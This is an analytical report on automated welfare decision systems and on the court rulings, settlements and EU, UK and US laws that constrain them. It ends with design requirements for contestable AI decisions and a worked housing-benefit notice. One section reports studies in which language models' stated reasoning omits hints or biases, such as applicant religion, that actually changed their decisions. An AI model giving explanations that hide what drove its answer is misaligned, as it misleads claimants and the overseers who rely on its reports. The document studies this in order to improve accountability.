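Hand-checking need not defeat the purpose of automation, because an audit needs staff for only a small sample of cases. DWP estimated that correcting a Universal Credit case takes an hour and a half. At that rate, 200 cases would take 300 hours, or about eight weeks' work for one person. Deciding a case afresh could take much longer, especially if the official has to obtain wage records from employers.

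If each case takes ten hours to audit at A$100 an hour, a sample of 200 costs A$200,000, and monthly audits throughout Robodebt's 52 months would have cost A$10.4 million. The two settlements provided for payments of up to about A$660 million, on top of the refunds. Most systems will never fail so badly, so the comparison should include the cost of audits that find nothing. The audits would still pay for themselves if they prevented one settlement of that size for every 63 systems.

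Governments already pay for manual checks when they expect to recover money. The National Audit Office credits DWP's Targeted Case Reviews with saving £581 million over three years, and the department has earmarked £6.7 billion for work on fraud and error between 2020–21 and 2028–29. Re-deciding a few hundred refusals a month would use a tiny part of that budget.

Stopping a system is more expensive, because the agency may keep paying people who do not qualify and may never get the money back. If the system collects debts, though, a pause usually only delays collection of the real ones. Reopening old cases also takes staff time, but much of the apparent cost is refunds of money the agency had no right to keep, such as Michigan's $20.8 million.

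## What courts required and what laws have added

Courts ordered few of the checks that would have found these errors sooner. Judge Winmill told Idaho to test its care formula regularly, but most judges dealt with the letters, the hearings or the legal basis for a calculation, because that was what the claimants had sued over. Europe also has general laws on automated decisions, which bind an agency before anyone sues, but they would have covered fewer of these systems than one might expect.

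### What judges ordered

In each of these cases, a court decided a point that the two sides disputed.

| Case | Legal ground | Order | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefit, 2019 | Benefits law | Count the costs parents actually paid; weigh hardship | The same court had ruled the opposite for years |
| SyRI, 2020 | Right to private life | Legislation unlawful | The model stayed secret |
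| Universal Credit, two wages in a month, 2020 | Irrationality | Fix the problem | No automatic correction of past awards |
| Universal Credit, four-weekly pay, 2021 | Irrationality | None; the claimant lost | Her loss of about £5,390 a year stood |
| Idaho care budgets, 2015 and 2016 | Due process | Explain cuts; repair the formula and appeals | No ruling on how much care anyone needed |
| Arkansas care hours, 2018 | State rule-making law | Stop using the formula until properly adopted | Same formula back within five months |
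| MiDAS, claim against the state, 2022 | State constitution | Claim for damages may proceed | No finding that the state broke the constitution |
| MiDAS, claims against officials, 2023 | Due process | None; the officials had immunity | Legality of the forms left open |
| TennCare, 2024 | Medicaid Act, due process, disability law | Practices unlawful; remedy to follow | Claimants did not seek damages |
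| BOSCO, 2025 | Right to public information | Release the source code | Covers one program |

The Idaho and Tennessee judges came closest to a common standard for notices. Both rejected notices that contained plenty of information but didn't give recipients a specific reason they could contest. Idaho had proposed sending each person their full calculation without explaining why the total had fallen, and TennCare had cited 95 pages of rules without identifying the one it had applied.

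Judges disagreed more about disclosing the method. Idaho's participants got the formula and the scoring booklet because they needed them to contest their own budgets. Civio had no benefit at stake, so it relied on freedom of information law. The Hague court refused to order disclosure of SyRI's models but held the secrecy against the state. That secrecy left people who were wrongly flagged with no way to find out.

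Only the Dutch Council of State ordered an agency to weigh people's circumstances before taking their money. The Australian payment cancellations raised the same issue more starkly, because the law gave officials discretion that nobody used. But the cancellations stopped on legal advice, without a court ruling.

None of the judgments in the table awarded compensation. The Hague ruling of November 2026 did hold the Dutch state liable to one mother's children, but the court has not yet set an amount.

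### What governments and companies agreed to

Most of the money came from settlements, in which the defendant agrees to terms and the court does not decide who was right.

| Case | What the defendant agreed to | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Amato's Robodebt case, 2019 | Her debt was invalid | Covered one debt |
| Robodebt class action, 2021 and 2026 | A$112 million, then up to A$548.5 million more | No finding of negligence or misfeasance |
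| *Zynda* (MiDAS), 2017 | Review the fraud findings and suspend collection | No compensation in the announced terms |
| *Bauserman* (MiDAS), 2022 | $20 million | About 3,000 people |
| *Cahoo* (MiDAS contractors) | $180,000 | Four people; liability undecided |
| Idaho care budgets, 2017 | Keep each person's highest budget until a new method is ready | No replacement by September 2025 |
| Elder's Arkansas case, 2023 | $120,000 each; care continues during timely appeals | Money for three people only |

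The government conceded Amato's case, and both sides agreed to the wording of the court declarations in that case and in the class action. The largest of these scandals therefore produced no contested court ruling on income averaging. A future government defending a similar method would have to answer two agreed declarations and a royal commission's findings, but no court would have already heard and rejected its arguments.

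Settlements can also include terms a judge might not have ordered. In Arkansas, Elder and two others sued over their own care, and the state agreed to continue care automatically for everyone in the program who appeals on time.

### What the courts did not require

No court in these cases banned automation as such. The Hague court accepted that governments may link records and use risk profiles to fight fraud. The Sixth Circuit majority thought it made no sense for a computer to decide whether someone had lied, though it did not hold that the constitution forbids this. But the Department of Labor, a federal regulator, did tell Michigan that a computer may not make a fraud determination.

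Several rulings left the agency free to continue once it had fixed its procedure. Arkansas held a public consultation and then continued with the same formula. Idaho may still set budgets by formula if it finds a reliable one and offers a real appeal, and the DWP still calculates Universal Credit by computer. The rulings allowed this because, in judicial review, a judge can order an agency to complete a legal step it skipped but has no authority to decide that nurses make better assessments than formulas.

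Claimants also lost on points that mattered to them, such as whether Idaho could cut necessary services to save money.

### Does litigation correct these systems?

A lawsuit by a few claimants can change a method for everyone. Seven people sued over the Arkansas formula, and the order protected about 8,800. Four women won the case on double-counted wages, a problem that may have affected 85,000 claimants. Amato contested one debt, and the government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income the same month. By then, legal advice, press criticism and hundreds of tribunal decisions had failed to stop Robodebt.

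Critics reply that lawsuits come too late and cover too few people. The Arkansas challenge took 16 months to stop the formula for everyone, and the Idaho and Universal Credit challenges took around two years or more. In the meantime, people lived on the wrong amount unless a judge protected them early, as Winmill did for the first 12 Idaho plaintiffs. Compensation reached even fewer people. The *Bauserman* class left out most of the people MiDAS had accused, and most people with unlawful Robodebts had not registered for the settlement by the 2026 hearing.

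Litigation also depends on someone knowing enough to sue, and people can see a cut in their care hours but not a risk score. And courts can entrench an error, as the Council of State did for years by approving all-or-nothing recovery of childcare benefit.

On this record, lawsuits are a slow but effective way to end an unlawful method, and a poor way to compensate the people it harmed. Relief could come sooner if judges more often kept benefits at the old level while a case was pending. Extending compensation to more people is harder, because deadlines, class definitions and registration requirements each exclude people harmed in the same way as those who won.

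### GDPR Article 22: when is a decision automated?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have a legal effect on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. Cutting off a benefit clearly has such an effect. Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it and includes suitable safeguards.

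Benefit agencies would normally rely on a law to authorise automated decisions, which weakens the article's protection. Its express rights to human intervention, to state one's view and to contest the decision apply only to decisions based on contract or consent. When a law authorises the decision, that law must supply the safeguards. However, a recital, an explanatory passage that helps courts interpret the GDPR, says that safeguards should in any case include human intervention, an explanation and a way to challenge the decision.

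For a decision to fall outside Article 22, an agency's employee must give the automated result more than "a token review", according to EU data protection authorities quoted in *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026). The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) went further in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated the probability that a person would repay a loan and sent this score to a bank. It argued that only the bank made a decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it.

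Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that this conclusion depended on the German court's report that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The CJEU was also concerned that people would otherwise lose the information rights that the GDPR attaches to automated decisions. It left the German court to decide whether national law contained a valid exception, as the National Law Review explains.

If a benefit agency's model flags 1,000 claims and staff stop payment on 970 of them, the agency would struggle under the SCHUFA reasoning to show that its staff were making the decisions. Its case would be much stronger if they stopped payment on 500. The court set no percentage, and a high one is not conclusive. Careful officials would also accept most flags from a very accurate model, so one would need to know what staff do when the model is wrong.

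Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes that, under the same ruling, Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it. According to Rijo, the European Commission has tried to change that reading. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that proposed amendments to the GDPR were still under negotiation in August 2026.

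If Article 22 had applied to Michigan, the state could not lawfully have let MiDAS find people guilty of fraud without a statute that authorised this and protected the accused. The SCHUFA ruling might also have covered many of the findings that employees made, since the employees followed the same logic trees as the computer.

The Dutch childcare scandal is a reason not to expect too much from these laws. The tax authority adopted its risk model in 2013, although a 1995 EU directive already contained an earlier version of Article 22. Parents did not know about the scores, so they could not complain about them.

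### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what counts as an explanation

The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The CJEU interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman the court calls CK because an automated credit check rated her as unable to pay. The credit agency told her little about how it had reached this result, and what it did tell her suggested that her credit was very good.

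In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the agency had broken the GDPR. CK then had to go to court again to enforce the ruling, and an expert drew up a list of what she should receive:

- the personal data used to score her;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value she got for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data earn the same value;
- other scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

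The CJEU did not adopt this list. It held that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed account of every step would meet this requirement. The complexity of a system does not excuse its owner from explaining it. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed her result.

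If a mother in the Dutch childcare case had asked how different data would have changed her risk score, an honest answer would have included her citizenship. But the agency would have chosen which changes to tell her about, and it could have mentioned only her income.

TennCare told people by letter that it had considered them for every kind of coverage, when its software had skipped some. That letter would not have met the EU standard, which requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", because it described the procedure TennCare was supposed to follow.

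For Robodebt, the right could have been decisive, because "We divided your yearly income by 26" is a concise, intelligible and accurate account of the procedure. The GDPR separately entitles people to a copy of their data, so the kitchen hand could also have checked his income record. But the explanation would have helped only people who understood that they could challenge the method, and Centrelink could still have rejected their answers.

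Dun & Bradstreet had also claimed that its method was a trade secret. The CJEU held that a company or agency making this claim must give the protected information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. A national law cannot impose a general rule against access, as Austria's did.

Under this rule, Idaho could not have withheld its budget formula simply by calling it a trade secret. The later dispute over the assessment manual is a closer case, because a publisher sold the manual. A court would have had to balance the two interests, much as Winmill did with the scoring booklet.

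The effect for SyRI is less certain. If a risk report counted as an automated decision, the state would have had to show its model to the judges or the regulator before refusing to disclose it to the people affected. The Hague court did not decide in 2020 whether a risk report counted. The later SCHUFA ruling strengthens the argument that it did, but a low SCHUFA score almost always led to a refusal, whereas a risk report led to an investigation. The GDPR also lets governments restrict these rights by law, if the restriction is necessary and proportionate.

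After winning an Austrian judgment, CK waited more than five years for the ruling on what it entitled her to. Rijo reports that in May 2025 an Austrian court applied the new standard and gave a credit agency four weeks to comply.

### The EU AI Act: which benefit systems does it cover?

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems by the risk they pose. Its high-risk list includes AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* (2026) gives examples from draft guidance, including AI that recommends to a caseworker whether to grant unemployment benefit and AI that ranks people for home care.

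According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), classification depends only on a system's intended purpose, so an agency cannot escape these rules by adding a human to the process. If several components together influence a decision, they count as one system. Tools for narrow or preparatory tasks, such as translating an application, can be exempt, but tools that profile people cannot. Profiling means automatically evaluating someone from personal data, so a fraud score would count as profiling.

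Developers of a high-risk system must examine its training data for bias, test its accuracy and document how it works. A public agency must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, assign competent people to oversee it, and tell those affected that it is in use.

The Act applies only to AI systems, as the European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) stress, and a recital excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. Reed Smith's *European Commission publishes guidelines on the definition of an AI system* lists basic data processing and some uses of linear or logistic regression among the exclusions. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties disputes the regression exclusion in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, arguing that the Act covers logistic regression when an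 agency uses it to decide who gets benefits.

| System | Technique | Covered by the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Division by 26 | Almost certainly not |
| Australian payment cancellations | A fixed rule | Almost certainly not |
| MiDAS fraud findings | Hand-written logic trees | Probably not |
| BOSCO | Coded eligibility rules | Probably not |
| Idaho care budgets | Regression formula | Disputed |
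| Dutch childcare risk model | Machine learning | Yes |
| Rotterdam fraud model | Machine learning | Yes |

It is unclear whether MiDAS would count as AI. The Commission includes some systems that reason from encoded rules, but a lookup that turns a ticked box into a fraud finding involves very little reasoning.

The Act would therefore probably not have covered Robodebt and MiDAS, which together made hundreds of thousands of unlawful or wrong decisions. Its scope is too narrow for benefit decisions, because losing an income harms a claimant just as much when the cause is simple arithmetic. For most other software, the designers' wish to avoid regulating every spreadsheet is understandable.

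The Act would have done more in the Dutch childcare case. A bias check on the risk model should have caught the citizenship question before launch, and parents would have learned that the authority was using a model on them. But it would not have changed the all-or-nothing recovery rule.

### Postponed duties and the right to explanation

In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties for new benefit systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to the amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database. A system already in use by then falls under the Act when its design changes significantly, and public authorities must in any case bring their older systems into line by August 2, 2030. An agency that launches a fraud model in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design could avoid the duties for almost three years.

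The Act also contains a right to an explanation. According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person significantly harmed by a decision can ask the agency to explain the main elements of the decision and the role a high-risk system played in it. The right covers decisions made "on the basis of the output" of the system, even if a human made the final choice, so it is useful where the GDPR falls short. AlgoSoc points out that the right applies only where EU law does not already provide one.

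It is not yet clear who can use Article 86. The article is in Chapter IX, and the postponement covers only certain sections of Chapter III. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the Act became generally applicable on August 2, 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed, and the transitional rule for older systems refers to the whole Act. An agency could plausibly argue that it owes no explanation for an existing system until 2030.

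A Rotterdam welfare recipient whose payments stopped after an investigation could have used Article 86 to learn that a model had selected her, if a court accepted that the decision to stop them was based on the model's output. Article 86 gives no right to have the decision changed, so she would still have had to appeal under Dutch law. A recipient whom investigators cleared would have had no adverse decision to ask about.

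### Britain loosens the limits

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of that version from February 5, 2026. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026) describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Organisations may now make significant decisions by software alone, but if a decision uses especially sensitive data, such as health records, they need explicit consent, or a legal or contractual basis combined with a substantial public interest.

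The organisation must tell people about these decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. For benefit claimants, the change is only partly a loss, because the old article already allowed automated decisions that a law authorised, and the new one lists safeguards that apply whatever the legal basis.

The rules cover only decisions without "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, about what counts as meaningful. A future minister could decide that a brief check by an employee is enough, which would remove the safeguards from every system that includes such a check. British courts also do not have to follow *SCHUFA* or *Dun & Bradstreet*, because the CJEU decided both after Britain had left the EU.

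Neither version would have helped Claire Woods, because a human applying the Universal Credit regulations would have reached the same award. The new safeguards also do little for people when the DWP's model refers their advance requests for a check. An employee makes the final decision, so the DWP can say that it involves a human, and the delay is probably too short to count as significant.

### The United States

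American claimants still rely mainly on due process and on the laws governing each benefit. Some of those laws are stricter than the European rules. For example, a 2016 Michigan statute prohibits finding fraud solely because a computer identified a discrepancy. If the legislature had passed it four years earlier, MiDAS's automatic fraud findings would have been unlawful. But the statute protects only people who claim unemployment benefits in Michigan.

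In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which told federal agencies to test and monitor AI that significantly affects people, and to offer those affected human review or an appeal where appropriate. The memorandum covers only federal agencies' own use of AI. It would not have changed the MiDAS, TennCare, Idaho or Arkansas cases because states ran those programs, even though the federal government paid for much of the care.

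California's privacy regulator has written rules on automated decision-making technology that take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Rijo. The rules apply to businesses, so Californians will have more say over a lender's algorithm than over one used by a state agency.

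## What an AI decision needs to be contestable

Most of the software in these scandals only applied rules and arithmetic that people had written, so the lessons do not automatically transfer to a system that learns its own rule or writes its own reasons. But some of the failures had nothing to do with the kind of software used, and AI makes others harder to detect.

### Which failures depend on the technique

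AI would not have given Robodebt a legal basis. A machine-learned model might have estimated the kitchen hand's fortnightly wages better than averaging did, but even a good estimate based on people like him is not evidence that he owed money.

An automated system can also shift the burden of proof or send misleading notices whatever technique it uses. An AI agent that emails a questionnaire, waits 14 days and drafts a fraud finding would repeat what MiDAS did. A notice written by AI could be friendlier than TennCare's and still make the same false statements.

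Three things do change. First, a learned model such as Rotterdam's has no readable rule that a lawyer can compare with the statute. A language model, which learns to read and write from vast amounts of text, can take the statute itself as an instruction, but a lawyer who reads the instruction still does not know how the model will apply it. Second, a language model may answer the same case differently on different runs. Third, the reasons it writes may leave out what changed its answer.

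Language models also have an advantage over the older systems, because they can read an explanation that doesn't fit any box on a form, such as a blind man's note that his daughter filed his reports for him.

### When the same case gets two answers

*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions (2025)* tested leading models on 500 hard questions drawn from court cases in which the judges had disagreed. The models sometimes picked one party as the winner and then picked the other when given exactly the same text, even at the setting meant to remove randomness.

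Newer models are more consistent. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three recent models each graded the same 15 Thai bar exam answers three times. Their self-consistency scores ranged from 0.88 to almost 1, where 1 means perfect agreement. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), five models built for quick decisions each answered the same 50 questions twice. Four made the same choice both times on every question, and the fifth did so on 96% of them. The probabilities behind the choices varied more, by up to 0.07 in one model. If an agency flags everyone above 0.80, a shift of that size could move a claimant from 0.78 to 0.85 and get them flagged.

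How an agency sets up a model can affect its decisions more than random variation between runs does. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had GPT-4o, an older model, sort 1,200 British parliamentary questions into 21 topics. Two identical runs disagreed on 2.78% of the questions on average. Yorke also compared eight reasonable set-ups, which differed in details such as whether the model was given worked examples. All eight were between 68% and 70% accurate, but they disagreed with one another on 24.3% of the questions. In a benefits agency, a claimant's result could similarly depend on which set-up an official happened to choose.

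Asking several times and taking the majority answer would not solve this. In Yorke's experiment, all eight set-ups gave the same label on 191 questions where the human label was different.

### Requirements for a single decision

The requirements below apply to any decision that cuts a benefit, ends it or creates a debt.

| Requirement | Reason | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A notice stating the facts used and the rule applied | TennCare cited 95 pages of rules, so people could not tell what to dispute | From the notice alone, a claimant can name evidence that would change the result |
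| A stored record that lets the agency rerun the decision | TennCare could not tell which other families it had misclassified | An outsider reruns the case and gets the same result, ten times out of ten for a language model |
| Evidence in the file before the agency acts | Robodebt issued debts without knowing fortnightly earnings | For each fact the rule requires, an official can open the document that proves it |
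| No adverse finding from silence alone | Thousands of MiDAS letters came back undelivered | The finding still stands if one ignores the missing reply |
| Continued benefits during an appeal | Arkansas left disabled people without help for months | Anyone who appeals on time gets her next payment in full without asking |
| A reviewer with the authority, time and information to decide afresh | Idaho's hearing officers could not change a budget | Reviewers correct errors that an auditor has planted in test files |
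| Correction at the data source | A wrong record produces the same error next month | The next run does not repeat the proposal |

A popular kind of AI explanation tells a person what change would have produced a different result, but it fails the test for the notice. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish recourse, in which a person accepts a decision as correct and tries to get a better one, from contestation, in which she thinks the decision is wrong. Telling a woman that she would qualify if she earned $100 less is advice for recourse, and it does not help her if the agency has counted her wages twice.

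The notice is often the only public justification for a decision about California's food aid. An agency could check its notices before sending them. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) describes a system for comparing California's food aid notices with the written eligibility rules, using 50 contested cases.

The stored record must contain the documents as they stood on the day of the decision, the model's version, instructions and settings, its output, and what any official did with it. Yorke lost the raw outputs of an April 2026 experiment when someone deleted the cloud environment that held them. An agency that lost its records this way could not defend its decisions. Reruns from this record need not match word for word. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that differences matter only if they affect the process. If ten reruns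 produce eight refusals and two approvals, the model's output is too unstable to support a refusal, and an official should decide the case without it.

American debt cases show why a person's silence is poor evidence that the claim against them is correct. Only 6% of people sued over debts in the Los Angeles Superior Court respond. If someone doesn't, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, and court staff spend about four minutes checking the papers. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment, and found that the court should have refused judgment in 4%, reduced the amount in 10% and demanded corrected papers in 32%. The law required the creditors to supply evidence, but the people most likely to notice that it was missing or wrong had not responded.

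### Do models state their real reasons?

A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers, but this text may omit something that influenced the answer, which is a problem if an agency pastes it into the notice. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 models multiple-choice questions with a hint added, for example that an expert favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, the written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model.

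A second result matters more for notices, because claimants would normally see only the final answer. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the models' working notes but in only 28.6% of their final answers.

An AI system's explanation can omit a factor that an agency must not use. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, gave seven models invented loan, job and university applications that differed in one detail. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, approved loans for members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than for otherwise identical applicants. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where this detail changed the decision. In one pair of applications, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem for one applicant and as acceptable for the other. Some models' decisions also depended on English proficiency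 or formal writing, though their explanations didn't mention it. This is worrying for claimants who must explain themselves in a second language.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) challenges these tests, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint, and that a model may mention a hint that had no influence on it. This objection weakens Young's percentages as a measure of honesty, but it is less important for benefits. If the notice omits a fact that changed the result, the claimant cannot dispute that fact, whether or not the omission counts as unfaithful.

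An agency should therefore not rely on a model's explanation of its own decision. The agency should have to justify the decision using the facts and rule stated in the notice, and the decision should be overturned if they do not support it. The agency can also test the stated reason by changing the fact it relies on in the stored record and running the case again several times. If the result is still a refusal, something else caused it.

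In a safer design, the model only finds the relevant facts and points to the documents, and an ordinary program that anyone can read applies the rule. Language models can help write that program. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* describes experiments in which they turned benefit policy into code more reliably when the logic was simple and the instructions were detailed, though people still had to check the results. This design suits a rule such as an income limit, but not a discretion like the one that went unused in Australia's payment cancellations, because an official has to weigh the circumstances and record how they did so.

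### What human reviewers catch

Most agencies promise that a human will check the AI's work, but this check is of little use if the human cannot tell good advice from bad.

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles answered difficult questions about food aid. Most of them saw suggestions from a simulated chatbot whose accuracy the researchers set between 53% and 100%. Caseworkers without suggestions got 49% of the questions right, while those with the most accurate chatbots got 76% right.

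Wrong chatbot suggestions made caseworkers much less accurate. On 35 questions for which some caseworkers had received a wrong suggestion, those without help got 38% right. A correct suggestion raised this to 73%, and a wrong one lowered it by 18 percentage points. On the easy questions, wrong suggestions cut accuracy by about two-thirds. Caseworkers' ratings of their chatbot had almost no relation to its accuracy.

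Even with a perfect chatbot, caseworkers got only 65% of hard questions right, because they often rejected good advice. Judges also depart from algorithmic advice. *Man and machine* (2026) cites a trial in which they followed a pretrial risk score's recommendations 70% of the time. Frequent disagreement therefore does not prove that review works, since reviewers may be overruling the system when it is right. *Humanwashing* (2026) cites a survey of over 100 studies in which humans and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two did alone.

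Reviewers may be least reliable when an AI is too harsh. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked education experts to correct deliberately wrong marks on students' work. When the original mark was too low, the experts' corrected marks were 22% further from the right one if the original was labelled as an AI's. Wrongly refusing someone a benefit is also a harsh error, though the study tested marking rather than benefit decisions.

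The best results came from a tool that made checking easy. Worledge and colleagues built an assistant that suggests whether a default judgment meets each legal requirement and highlights the supporting passage in the original papers. A separate step confirms that each quotation appears there. In a trial with 66 law students, those using the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster, and they caught most of its mistakes. When creditors had asked for more than their original claim allowed, students spotted 94% of the defects with the assistant and 61% without it, although there were only 18 such defects.

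A trial in Colorado was less successful. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) built a tool that drafts follow-up questions for unemployment claimants and employers. Eight officials used it in alternate weeks on old cases. All eight called it useful, but it saved only four seconds on average, and quality reviewers did not prefer the drafts written with its help. The officials had to edit its questions, which took about as long as writing their own. The students in Los Angeles, by contrast, could confirm a date by looking at a highlighted line, which is much quicker than searching 55 pages for it.

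The two trials differ in many ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, an agency has good reason to require an AI's proposal to link each fact to its source. Reviewers should also write down their own provisional answer before they see the proposal. Otherwise, as Huang and Grote point out, a claimant has to work out both how the model produced the recommendation and how the official used it.

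### Nevada's AI for unemployment appeals

Nevada has started using generative AI in unemployment appeals, where many victims of the older systems first reached a human. Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) reports that a referee hears the parties by video and software transcribes the hearing. Google's AI then compares the transcript with earlier cases and the law, and drafts a decision for the referee to check.

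Nevada approved the $2.6 million contract in August 2024. In March 2026, The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported that the agency would start using the tool within weeks. Poor accuracy had delayed it. In tests on old appeals, the tool had cited the wrong Nevada law and overlooked documents. The agency's director, Christopher Sewell, said the agency had fixed these faults. *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion piece in the same outlet by human resources consultant Bryan Driscoll, says the tool is now in use but gives no results from live cases.

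*Transforming Public Service* (2025), an award entry by the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation, listed a cut of up to 75% in turnaround time among the agency's "early results". The rollout was still months away, so that figure is very unlikely to describe routine use.

With AI, a decision takes 15 to 35 minutes, including about five for the AI and 10 to 30 for the human check. Without AI, it takes between 10 minutes and several hours. Complex appeals could therefore become much faster, while the simplest might take longer.

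The contract requires the AI's decisions to be correct at least nine times out of ten, as judged by state workers. At exactly that rate, 100 of every 1,000 appeals would get a wrong draft, and if referees caught half of those, 50 people or employers would receive a wrong ruling. Referees working alone also make mistakes, and without knowing how many, nobody can tell whether the tool improves on them. The workers who measure its accuracy should decide each case before seeing the draft, since a fluent draft may persuade them.

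An error at this stage is hard to undo because, as *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024) notes, a Nevada district court cannot substitute its own judgment for the referee's. Claimants' consent is not required to use AI, and Driscoll says it is unclear whether the agency will even tell them. A claimant who does not know about the draft cannot ask whether the referee checked it. Nevada's design gives the referee full authority and access to the evidence, but whether she has enough time depends on how strictly the agency enforces its targets.

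### A notice about housing benefit

Suppose a city pays a tenant $600 a month in housing benefit. She earns $1,900 a month, and the benefit ends if the people living in her home earn more than $2,400 in total. In June, an AI system finds that her son Daniel earns $1,100 and proposes to end the benefit. Daniel moved out in March. A poor notice might read:

> Our AI eligibility system has reviewed your housing benefit. It considered your income, your household and other relevant information, and gave your case an eligibility score of 18%. You no longer qualify under the Housing Benefit Rules. Your payments will stop on July 1. You have 30 days to appeal.

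She would probably guess that the problem was her own income and send payslips, which would confirm a figure the city already had right. A sufficient notice would read:

> We propose to end your housing benefit of $600 a month on August 1. We have not made a decision yet. Under section 12 of the Housing Benefit Rules, the benefit ends if the people living in your home earn more than $2,400 a month in total. In May you earned $1,900 and your son Daniel earned $1,100, a total of $3,000. We counted Daniel because his employer and the city register list your address for him, and because your landlord's letter of January 12 names him. We have nothing more recent about where he lives. If he has moved out, we will count only your wages and your benefit will continue. Please tell us when he left and how to reach him, and we will check. You can also send any proof you have. An AI system read the letter,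 matched the records and proposed this result. Maria Okafor, a benefits officer, has checked the documents and will make the decision. Please call, write or visit by July 15. If we do not hear from you, we will try to reach you by phone and in person before we decide. If we end your benefit, you have 30 days to appeal, and we will keep paying you until an independent reviewer decides. If you lose, we may ask you to repay the money from August 1. You can see your whole file, and the Tenants' Advice Centre can help you for free.

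The tenant calls and says Daniel is sleeping on a friend's sofa and has no lease. The officer cannot reach him and ends the benefit based on the three records. The tenant appeals, and the August payment arrives as usual.

The reviewer reads the documents before looking at the AI's proposal. She notices that the January letter cannot show where Daniel lived in June. The employer and the register both took his address from forms he had filled in before he moved, so their records match but are both out of date. She phones Daniel and his friend, believes them, and finds that he left in March. The household's income is therefore $1,900, and the benefit continues.

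She then reruns the case from the stored record, leaving out Daniel's wages. The system now proposes to continue the benefit, which fits the reason in the notice. If it had still proposed to end the benefit, the city would have had to look for a cause the notice didn't mention.

The city still has to correct its household record, mark the letter as out of date and ask Daniel to update the register and inform his employer. Otherwise the system may propose the same thing in September. The city should also look for other tenants whose households the system has worked out from old letters. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* suggests a public register of appeals, their outcomes and the rule changes that follow, which would let other tenants learn from this case.

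A notice can't help a claimant if the rule itself is unjust. If a city took back a year's benefit whenever a household exceeded the limit by $1, she could understand the decision and still lose her appeal. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) draws on interviews to argue that individual explanations and challenges cannot correct a bad policy built into an AI system. People need to challenge the policy collectively, or help shape the system before the agency uses it.

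### Speed, cost, fraud and consistency

These safeguards take time and money. The sufficient notice delays the city's savings by a month and requires an officer to read the documents. Continuing benefits during an appeal costs more. Suppose 200 tenants appeal, each appeal takes two months, and half of them win. The city pays the 100 tenants who lose $120,000 that it may never recover. If it had stopped payment, the 100 who win would have gone without the same amount while they waited. The city can spread its loss over its budget, but each of those tenants would be $1,200 short on rent.

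A weakness of the rule about silence is that a claimant who knows she no longer qualifies could ignore every letter. An agency cannot keep paying someone indefinitely without a way to confirm that she is eligible. After it has tried to reach her by several means and checked its own records, it could reasonably pause her payments, provided that it restores and backdates them if she responds and qualifies. It should not treat her silence as proof of debt or fraud, because either finding requires evidence of what she received or intended.

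Advance notice may also help a dishonest claimant invent evidence. An agency can justify acting first and holding a hearing within days when it has strong evidence of fraud, such as a claim in a dead person's name, but not when it has only a high risk score.

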